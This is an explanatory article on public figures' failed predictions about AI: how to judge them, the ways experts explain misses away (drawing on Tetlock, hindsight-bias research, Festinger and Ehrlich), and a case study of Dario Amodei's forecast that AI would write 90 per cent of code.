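# Failed AI predictions by public figures: how they respond, what rewards them, and whether to trust them again

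## What counts as a failed prediction about AI?

People have made public predictions about artificial intelligence for about as long as the field has had a name. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Executives, researchers and commentators have since given dates for self-driving taxis, the automation of programming and machines cleverer than any person. Sceptics have also said that computers could not do things that they did soon afterwards. Many of these people kept making predictions, so their listeners have to decide how much to trust the next one. Before holding a failed prediction against someone, though, listeners have to establish that it failed, which is often harder than it sounds.

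### The parts of a prediction

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts any falsifiable statement about the future of AI as a prediction. Someone who believes the statement should expect to see different things from someone who doesn't. For a third person to grade it later, it needs an event, a deadline, a level of confidence and a resolution criterion, the test for whether the event happened.

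In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, wrote that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". He specified an event, a deadline of the end of 2025, and a rough probability, since "probably" means better than even odds. But he gave no criterion for what counts as smarter and did not say how to measure it. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of her own and other people's forecasts, Taylor still graded the claim "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to judge.

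Small changes of wording can move the deadline. In an April 2024 interview, Musk said "probably around the end of next year", according to Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024) quotes a looser line from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years". The first deadline passed in December 2025 and the second in April 2026, so a sympathetic reader could have waited four more months before counting the prediction as failed.

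Now take a claim with no deadline at all. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The next day came Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Perhaps it will. But Romero named no date and nothing in particular that has to change, so nothing that happens in 2030 or 2050 could oblige him to take it back. (He sees the complaint coming and jokes about the phrase himself.)

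Experts do this too. In the lecture where he made his chess prediction, Simon also said that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future". At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study of old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, found that many were too imprecise to judge.

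A good criterion makes a prediction easy to grade. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to "100k" that his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2025. AGI usually means a system that can do most of what human minds can do, but people disagree about where the line falls. Taelin defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems as competently as he does in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Taylor evaluated the prediction in one word, "False".

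### Forecasts, targets, promises, warnings and scenarios

A forecast reports what the speaker believes will happen, whereas a target is what the speaker means to achieve, and managers often set targets they expect to miss. A sales promise is meant to get a customer or an investor to act. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a list of 44 failed claims, includes a corporate goal of a billion AI agents set by Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. The compilers acknowledge that it was a goal but still grade it on the number and the date. That is a fair record of what happened but weak evidence about Benioff's judgement, because nobody knows what number he privately expected.

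Warnings pose a different problem, because a warning that people heed may prevent what it describes. Armstrong and colleagues examined a paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro on the dangerous drives that advanced AI systems would have. They concluded that it held up much better as an account of what could happen than of what must happen. A warning with a date, though, is also a forecast. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, said in 2025 that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds dead or billions in damage, seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor graded this "likely false". The absence of such an incident would not have been enough to show that the forecast was false, because Brundage predicted only that AI would be capable of causing one.

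A scenario is a story about one way that events might go. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, which describes the development of superhuman AI in close detail. Detail makes a story easier to think about but less likely to come true as written. If ten independent details each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, roughly agreed that its overall course was what the team thought most likely, but that many of its details were individually improbable. It makes little sense to count each wrong detail as a failed prediction, but the scenario's general claims about how fast AI improves and what speeds it up can fairly be judged as predictions.

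Speakers benefit from not saying whether a statement is a forecast, a goal or a warning. A chief executive who says that a product will be ready next year can attract orders, investment and press coverage straight away. If the product isn't ready by then, the executive can say the statement was only a goal, though few people would have heard that if the product had arrived on time. A commentator who predicts a catastrophe can likewise call the prediction a warning later. Listeners can protect themselves only by asking which kind of statement it is before the deadline, when a speaker who calls it a goal or a warning would still give up some of the benefits of a forecast.

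### Unlucky, late or mistaken

When a forecast event does not happen, the forecaster may still have done nothing wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims at that confidence come true, and a well-calibrated person who says "70 per cent" will miss three times in ten. Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, put 60 per cent on one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. (These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) None of the models did, but good 60 per cent forecasts fail two times in five, so this miss on its own is hardly a mark against him. David Patterson, whom Taylor also quotes, said in 2025 that there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026. He allowed no possibility of error, so one miss will be enough to show that his confidence was wrong.

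A run of misses is more informative than a single miss. Five independent 70 per cent forecasts all fail only about once in 400 tries. But forecasts about AI are seldom independent, which makes a run of misses less informative than it would otherwise be. Someone who expects fast progress in general will be wrong about coding, robots and medicine in the same slow year, and those misses may amount to little more than one mistake.

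Some forecasts fail even though they were the best available. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions wildly inaccurate. They also think a careful reader in 1955 would have had good reason to trust it, given who wrote it and how well it broke the problem down. Their criticism is that it didn't express doubt.

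Some predictions fail only on timing. McLau's event, or something very close to it, happened within nine months after his deadline. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and that the Riemann proof followed in November, both of them problems on the Millennium list. The prediction still failed, because the deadline was part of the claim, but someone who had acted on the forecast would have been early rather than foolish.

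In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints this forecast with three others for the same decade: a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. But Simon had based his confidence on programs that used human-style rules of thumb, and Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions on hardware that nobody had in 1957.

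The early researchers were also wrong about what success at chess would mean. They believed that whoever understood great chess would have reached the core of human thought, according to a history of the field quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else. If a forecaster is wrong only about timing, a listener can push the dates back. A listener can't correct for a mistaken idea of how AI works in the same way, because the forecaster's next prediction will come from the same idea.

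### Most likely year and median

Forecasters often sum up their views in a single year, usually the mode or the median. The mode is the year they think most likely. The median is the date by which they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the event has happened. The two can be years apart. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with the remaining 45 per cent spread over later years or "never". The mode is 2027, and the forecaster can truthfully call it the most likely year while being 80 per cent sure that AGI will not arrive then. The median is the middle of 2030, because the running total is 45 per cent at the end of 2029 and 55 per cent a year later.

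The *AI 2027* team had exactly this trouble with the press. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they object that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers compared the team's old mode with newer medians and so overstated how far it had retreated. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a move of about two and a half years. Measured from the 2027 in the title, it looks like three and a half. The team concedes that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. (It has since moved its dates earlier again, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains.)

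### Misses in both directions

AI's founders did promise too much. Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved, and by any ordinary meaning of "generation", that prediction had failed by the end of the century. But some of the famous examples are weaker than their reputation suggests. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had denied the quotation at the time and later called it "made up", and that the article contained many other errors. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". That prediction failed as written, but it comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep, so he was not forecasting a world without human work.

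Sceptics have made failed predictions too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in 1965, and Armstrong and colleagues think he was right about a great deal, including how badly computers would struggle with ambiguous language. But he also suggested that digital computers were near their limit and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent ones. Computers went on to become better at chess than any human, and Dreyfus later said he had never called such achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues still judge him by the 1965 text, partly because people misremember their own failed predictions as correct, which is a good reason to judge optimists by their original words too.

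More recent underestimates were expressed as numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so, and the experts gave them 8.6 per cent. A 2.3 per cent forecast implies a 97.7 per cent chance that the event will not happen, so it should be judged in the same way as an executive's near-certainty that it will. Forecasters do not consistently underestimate AI progress, however. Many expected top scores of around 90 per cent on a well-known coding test by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* tries to explain why the actual figure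 stayed nearer 80.

### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Only two of the 44 failed claims on Keenable's list were too pessimistic. Bold claims are much more likely to end up on such a list, so this doesn't mean that optimists are wrong 21 times as often as pessimists. Taylor makes the same caveat about her own collection, noting that most people who make striking near-term predictions expect AI to be impressive soon.

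AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why published AI predictions skew toward early dates. People tend to publish views they think are unusual, and an event ten years away worries them more than one a century away. Optimists are also more likely to enter the field and become its experts. Record-keeping can add to the bias. One dataset counted a bet over whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction by Ray Kurzweil, who said yes, but recorded nothing for Mitchell Kapor, who said no. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which doubters also answer, and very roughly estimated that these biases make the median predicted date less than ten years earlier.

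Early AI predictions show that a few outspoken people can obscure what others in their field believe. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI, cited by Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within twenty years. Another 42 per cent thought they would take more than fifty, but few of these doubters had a reason to write a paper saying so.

Failed predictions are also easier to spot when they have deadlines. Anyone can check "AI will do this by 2025" when the deadline passes, but "AI will never do this" could fail at any time, and its failure tends to go unnoticed unless somebody remembers who said it. A list of failed predictions leaves out the correct ones, so nobody can use it alone to work out how often a person is wrong.

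### Four ways to respond

When a prediction hasn't come true by its deadline, the person who made it can acknowledge the miss, reinterpret the claim, stay silent, or repeat the prediction with a later date.

Acknowledging a failed prediction means naming it and saying that it was wrong. In 2023, Taylor guessed that language models would still be failing simple word puzzles in 2025, and she marks that guess "False; I underestimated LLM progress". The journalist Dylan Matthews, who had been a doubter, comes close to doing the same in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He recalls thinking that acquaintances who staked their careers on AI were making a bad bet, and asks what he should learn from "bungling this".

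Reinterpreting a failed prediction means giving its words a new meaning that makes it correct. Simon came close to this in 1998, when a philosopher emailed to ask where his chess prediction had appeared. He supplied the reference and added that he regarded all four of his predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Yet he also noted that his timing on chess had been off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

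Silence is the hardest response to document because it leaves nothing to quote. A forecaster who seems silent may also have admitted the mistake in an interview that no one transcribed.

Musk's follow-up to his 2024 claim is an example of the last response. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and otherwise "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026. The new prediction had a later date and described a more capable AI, and he sounded more certain of it.

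Moving a predicted date before it arrives does not count as a failure. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. He was changing his mind as the evidence came in. Even after a miss, a new date can be honest if the speaker mentions the old one. Otherwise it is deflection, the general term for any response that avoids acknowledging the miss.

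## How do experts explain away failed forecasts?

Experts were explaining away failed forecasts long before the current arguments about AI, and some of the best evidence comes from experts on world politics. In the late 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking specialists to predict what would happen in the countries they studied. After the deadlines passed, he asked them what they made of the results. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he reported that, on average, the experts who had been wrong were almost as sure of their understanding as those who had been right.

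### Tetlock's interviews

In 1988 Tetlock asked 38 specialists on the Soviet Union how the Communist Party would change over the next five years, for example whether it would become more authoritarian. He asked 26 specialists on South Africa whether white minority rule would last, and 29 specialists on Canada whether Quebec would secede. Many of the experts were wrong. Within a few years the Soviet Union had dissolved, South Africa had held an election open to all races, and Quebec was still part of Canada.

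In the second round of interviews, the experts used nine-point scales to rate how much they agreed with statements about their forecasts. The table gives some of the mean ratings.

| What the experts rated | Forecast failed | Forecast came true |
|---|---|---|
| Background conditions changed | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| Only the timing was off | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Forecasting is not a serious exercise anyway | 7.2 | 4.2 |
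| Confidence in their own understanding | 6.5 | 6.8 |

Tetlock calls arguments like the first three "belief-system defences" because they let an expert accept that a forecast failed and keep the worldview that produced it. He also studied a fourth argument, that the predicted event almost happened.

Most forecasts assume that other things will stay roughly as they are. An expert who blames a failed forecast on changed background conditions is claiming that this assumption failed and the reasoning was fine. Sometimes that is true, but something important changes in almost any country over five years, so an expert who wants this defence can nearly always find a change to cite.

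Some experts also had plausible evidence for claiming that the event they predicted almost happened. Specialists who had expected a more authoritarian Communist Party pointed to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which they thought had come close to succeeding. Those who had expected white rule to continue in South Africa tended to say that it could easily have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Anyone who had predicted Quebec's secession could cite the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Such a near miss is a reasonable defence for someone who had put the chance of secession at 60 per cent, but a much weaker one for someone who had put it at 95.

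The gap between the two groups was smallest for timing. An expert who says that only the timing was off may well be right, as Herbert Simon was about chess, but this defence is very easy to make without giving a new date. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls an earlier review of well-known futurists whose predictions had nearly all gone badly. They could still say that perhaps a quarter of what they predicted had happened, only two to twenty times later than they expected, and many of them counted this as having been right.

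Experts whose forecasts came true had nothing to explain, so they were naturally less inclined to say that conditions had changed or that the timing was off. The statement that politics is too unpredictable for forecasts to mean much is more revealing, because it applies equally to experts who guessed right. They should have agreed with it just as strongly, but their average rating was 4.2, against 7.2 for the experts who had been wrong. Either those who had been wrong recognized the role of luck too late or those who had been right were ignoring it, and probably both.

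In the last row of the table, the two groups differed by only 0.3 points. An expert could consistently blame an unforeseeable shock for a failed forecast and say the original analysis was sound, but the difference should have been larger if the failures had taught the experts much about the limits of their knowledge. In a follow-up, *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), Tetlock found that mistaken experts who relied heavily on these defences tended to keep their old confidence, while those who didn't rely on them lowered it. Experts who were initially more confident tended to use more defences.

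### The need for closure

Some experts defended themselves much more than others, and Tetlock could partly predict which ones by measuring their need for closure, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People with a strong need for closure settle on an explanation quickly and hold on to it when contrary evidence turns up.

His questionnaire had eight items, such as "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently" and "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways". People don't always describe themselves accurately, so Tetlock also asked the experts whether the twentieth century had to be as violent as it was. Two raters, who did not know what he was testing, scored the answers from 1 to 7 by how well they handled causes with opposing effects. An answer that nationalism and mass-produced weapons guaranteed disaster scored 1. The two measures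 agreed well, so Tetlock combined them. The experts who most wanted closure and simplicity were the most likely to say that they had almost been right.

Experts of this type thought history had nearly gone another way when that rescued a forecast, but denied it when that threatened a theory. In another study in the same paper, Tetlock gave experts alternative histories that challenged their theories. For example, some scholars of international relations believe that when one state grows too powerful, the others will combine against it, which makes Hitler's defeat look more or less inevitable. Tetlock asked whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing airfields and radar stations. Experts committed to the theory resisted such suggestions, most often by arguing that the change would not have mattered much in the end. The resistance was again strongest among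 those with a high need for closure.

Open-mindedness causes errors of its own. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to imagine how the Cuban missile crisis could have ended differently. This made the experts less certain that the peaceful outcome had been inevitable, which was probably healthy. But as people split a possibility into more and more detailed stories, they tend to give each story too much weight, until the stories' combined probability exceeds that of the original possibility. Experts with a low need for closure were especially prone to this mistake.

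### Telling a defence from an excuse

Tetlock warned against treating every such argument as "transparently defensive post hocery". Coups do sometimes fail narrowly, and some forecasts depend on conditions that nobody could have expected to change. His ratings show that people who were wrong used these arguments more often, but not which of the arguments were correct.

One way to check such an explanation is to see whether the forecaster stated the condition beforehand. Suppose a specialist said in 1988 that white rule in South Africa would harden for as long as P. W. Botha led the government. Botha resigned in 1989, so the condition no longer held and the forecast was never tested. A specialist who made the same prediction without conditions, and first mentioned the change of president in 1994, has a much weaker defense. The change may still explain what happened, but the forecaster had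 not allowed for it and so should have been less confident.

It also helps to ask whether the forecaster would have accepted the same defence from an opponent. If the 1991 coup had succeeded, specialists who had predicted a more liberal Soviet Union could have said that it nearly failed. Forecasters who would have rejected that excuse should not defend their own failed forecasts by saying the coup nearly succeeded. The same standard applies to people who were right. An expert who confidently predicted that Quebec would stay in Canada should admit to having been almost wrong, since it stayed by a single percentage point, but hardly anyone volunteers this.

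Neither check is perfect. Nobody can list every condition in advance, and trying would make the forecast too hedged to be useful. But a forecaster who sincerely blames a surprise has learned that such surprises happen, so their next forecast should be less certain. If an AI executive blames a missed date on a chip shortage and then announces the next date with the same confidence, either the shortage wasn't the real reason or the executive has learned nothing from it.

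### Misremembering the forecast

Forecasters often don't remember what they predicted, although everything above assumes that they do. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how well students at two Israeli universities remembered their predictions about Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing to a joint space programme. Some time after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to fill in the same questionnaire with the same numbers, reconstructing any they had forgotten. The students then said which of the events they believed had happened.

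About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The figure was 67 per cent when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84 per cent when they were three to six months apart, although that difference was of borderline statistical significance. The students had also forgotten being surprised. They believed that 10 per cent of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but that very few of the events they remembered giving a low probability had.

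Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The participants were students with no reputation at stake, and many of them missed the second session, but the finding does not rest on one experiment. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers that feature the bias and reports that it appears in people around the world, young and old. A book on intelligence analysis from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applies the Nixon experiment to professionals, and adds that analysts rarely seem, or let themselves seem, very surprised by events.

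Fischhoff and Beyth explain why misremembering a forecast makes it harder to learn from. A forecaster might give an event a 30 per cent chance, be unprepared when it happens, and later remember having said 50. The forecaster then resolves to be readier for 50 per cent events. The next 30 per cent event will still come as a surprise, because the forecaster has not learned that events with that rating happen quite often.

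The bias was much weaker for events that did not happen. Only 57 per cent of the students tended to remember giving these events lower probabilities than they had, which is not clearly different from chance. AI optimists usually fail by predicting events that do not happen, while sceptics usually fail by calling events impossible that then happen. This evidence suggests that sceptics are more likely to misremember their forecasts honestly, which may explain why Hubert Dreyfus later insisted he had never called certain achievements impossible. Optimists who claim they never expected much have less of an excuse. In either case, a dated quotation settles what the person predicted, and showing it to them is fairer than accusing them of lying.

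### The flying saucers that did not come

The most famous account of people holding on to a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Festinger's team joined the group undercover. According to the book, when neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the world had been spared. The believers, who had avoided publicity until then, began to seek converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with events. He argued that people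 relieve it by strengthening the belief they have invested most in.

Writers should probably stop using this neat story to explain any pundit who won't back down. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and the flying-saucer magazines of the period, and concluded that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew it. Martin's group had looked for converts well before the deadline, writing to editors and planning a book. A note from Festinger's team dated 19 December describes the recruiting as almost organised. The group broke up soon after the failure, and none of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings that Kelly examined defends the prediction or the message that replaced it.

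The researchers also helped to produce what they reported. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Her chief disciple, the physician Charles Laughead, followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and said, "I can't afford to doubt". The team took this speech as confirmation of its theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin did not write the message about the world being spared until after that.

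Later researchers who watched other groups through failed prophecies mostly didn't find the burst of recruiting either. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failure either produced no burst or reduced recruiting.

Kelly says that Martin "recanted" afterwards, which seems too strong. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Both reinterpreted the prediction without saying it was wrong, and both went on believing in messages from space. Aaron Gulyas, a historian quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, objects that Kelly pays too little attention to this, since their commitment to such beliefs deepened after the failure. He also thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance holds up despite the flaws in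 the study. Kelly replies that Festinger's claim was about the specific prophecy, and that belief in it did not last.

Kelly makes the stronger case about the book, but Gulyas's point fits Tetlock's findings rather well. Martin gave up the date and the flood but kept the wider belief that had produced them, much as the political experts gave up their forecasts but kept their confidence. A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a prediction, saw it fail, and responded by promoting their theory vigorously and with great success, which may make them a better example of the theory than Martin was.

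### Paul Ehrlich's fifty years

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, had much longer to reconsider. He wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968 with his wife Anne, who was not credited, and it sold three million copies. In it he predicted worldwide famine and hundreds of millions of deaths. Luu collects several of his predictions that had deadlines. In the book he wrote that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980". In 1970 he said that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct within ten years. In a 1971 speech he said that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be a small group of impoverished islands with some 70 million hungry people, and that he would take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000".

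The bet on England was the most defensible of these, since even money means a 50 per cent chance. Ehrlich later admitted that he would have lost it, then added that if you look closely at England, "They're having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else." He did concede the bet, but he also replaced the end of England with a claim that is true of every country in every year.

In Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, an interview about forty years after their book, the couple accepted that famines had been smaller than they expected. They then went straight on to the ozone layer and global warming, dangers they said they had missed or underestimated. Anne Ehrlich also said that they had predicted the population would double by 2003 and that it had not, "I think in part because of the impact of our book". Stanford Magazine's obituary of Paul Ehrlich, *Biologist Who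 Warned About Population Growth*, reports some critics' complaint that he never acknowledged that some of his catastrophic predictions may have been premature or wrong, which isn't quite fair given what the couple accepted in the interview.

They admitted mistakes of detail, but not that the theory behind them might be wrong. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) called the book's basic message "even more important today" than when it came out. According to *The population bomb four decades on*, a critical commentary from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, they also suggested in that paper that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was too much optimism. In 2015 Ehrlich said of the book, "My language would be even more apocalyptic today." Luu, who looked Ehrlich up while wondering what the AI sceptic Ed Zitron might say in future, had expected him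 to argue that the warning had averted the disaster, and was surprised that he still insisted it was coming.

Despite all this, he kept his standing among scientists. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called him a "visionary". In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) was annoyed that the tribute didn't mention Ehrlich's support for coercive sterilisation in India.

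Anne Ehrlich's defence deserves serious consideration, because the book was a warning as well as a forecast. Birth rates did fall in much of the world, and the book may have contributed a little. But the defence doesn't work for India, the subject of one of the book's most specific predictions. India's population went on to double, so slower growth cannot have saved it. Indian farmers grew far more food with the new crop varieties and methods of the Green Revolution, and the average Indian ate more than before. Paul Ehrlich had not made his forecast conditional on farming staying as it was. In 1967 he had called for an end to emergency food aid to India, arguing that its case was hopeless.

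## How have AI executives responded to their missed predictions?

Unlike Paul Ehrlich, AI executives help bring about the events they forecast, and their companies often hold the only figures that could show whether a forecast came true. This ought to make them better forecasters than outsiders, but it also makes their explanations harder to check. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all expected things of AI that didn't happen on time, and they have responded quite differently.

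### Amodei and 90 per cent of the code

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

The deadline for 90 per cent was therefore September 2025. The claim about all code was less definite because it included the word "may", which people tend to leave out when they repeat the prediction.

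Amodei did not say whose code he meant. His opening words, "what we are finding", suggest that he was generalising from his own company, but it was natural to take "the code" to mean programming in general. On that reading the forecast failed badly. In September 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code, and only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is rough evidence, but both estimates are far below the 90 per cent Amodei predicted. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs a software startup, told the same reporters that 90 per cent might be right for the parts of a website or app that users see, but was much too high for the systems behind them. Taylor judged the forecast "false in the relevant sense"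 and added that the number of lines was not a relevant measure.

Amodei defended himself that month, saying that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude" and that people thought events had falsified his prediction "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He was right that the prediction was not about firing engineers. But his critics mainly complained about the share of code, and the low end of his range was below the 90 per cent he had predicted.

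In October he went further. He told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. Benioff asked whether Claude was now writing 90 per cent of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei replied, "not uniformly." Several news articles reported his first statement but left out this qualification.

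In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt checked the claim. He gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by counting only Anthropic's code, and mainly the code that its staff merge into a shared codebase. From public statements and private conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote about 50 per cent of those lines. A minority of teams reached 90 per cent. The company-wide share would be closer to 90 per cent if it included all code that was at all useful, even scripts run once and thrown away, but few people use that measure when they ask how much code an engineer has written.

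Outsiders could not check Greenblatt's private sources, but Anthropic later published a figure that supports him. Its paper *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of merged code in May 2026. That share had climbed over a long period from almost nothing, so it is very unlikely to have been 90 per cent seven months earlier. The claim described as "absolutely true" was therefore very probably false for the company as a whole.

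Greenblatt objected more to Amodei's response than to his forecast. Amodei had an incentive to suggest that he had been right and that AI was advancing quickly, and Greenblatt concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on a question this simple. He still trusted precise claims in Anthropic's formal reports on its models, which have more safeguards against false statements. He also conceded that anyone who listened to Amodei's whole exchange with Benioff could have got roughly the right idea.

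### Wrong or early?

The share kept rising. Before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code, so Amodei was predicting an enormous change from a very low starting point. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of contributions to the codebase. That figure comes from the company's amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief from a Chinese financial news site. The French trade press had already picked out the 90 per cent figure in October, in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). (Headlines can run ahead of the numbers here. The Decoder covered the June paper, with its figure of more than 80 per cent, under a headline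 of over 90.)

If the May and September figures count the same thing, Claude's share of Anthropic's code passed 90 per cent between 14 and 18 months after the forecast. Amodei had allowed six months at most, and Greenblatt had guessed nine to fifteen, so even his correction may have been slightly too optimistic. The prediction missed its deadline on any reading. For Anthropic's own code, it came true about a year late, and someone who had planned around it would have been better off than someone who expected AI's share to rise slowly over a decade. For code in general, it was wrong. Anthropic's figures don't change that, because a company that builds coding tools and urges its staff to use them is far from a typical software employer.

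The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how much of the work AI has taken over. If an engineer who writes 100 lines a day has an AI system add 900 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90 per cent, but the engineer still writes as much as before. Anthropic's figures show some of this effect. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the remaining 20 per cent was still about 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. By the third quarter, 金融界 reports, average output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and it is hard to believe that this measures anything except volume.

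Estimates of the real productivity gain are much lower. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent said access to Anthropic's best model quadrupled their output, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat smaller. Greenblatt had guessed in 2025 that AI could write 90 per cent of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive. By Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work in September 2026, when Claude's share of code contributions exceeded 90 per cent (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

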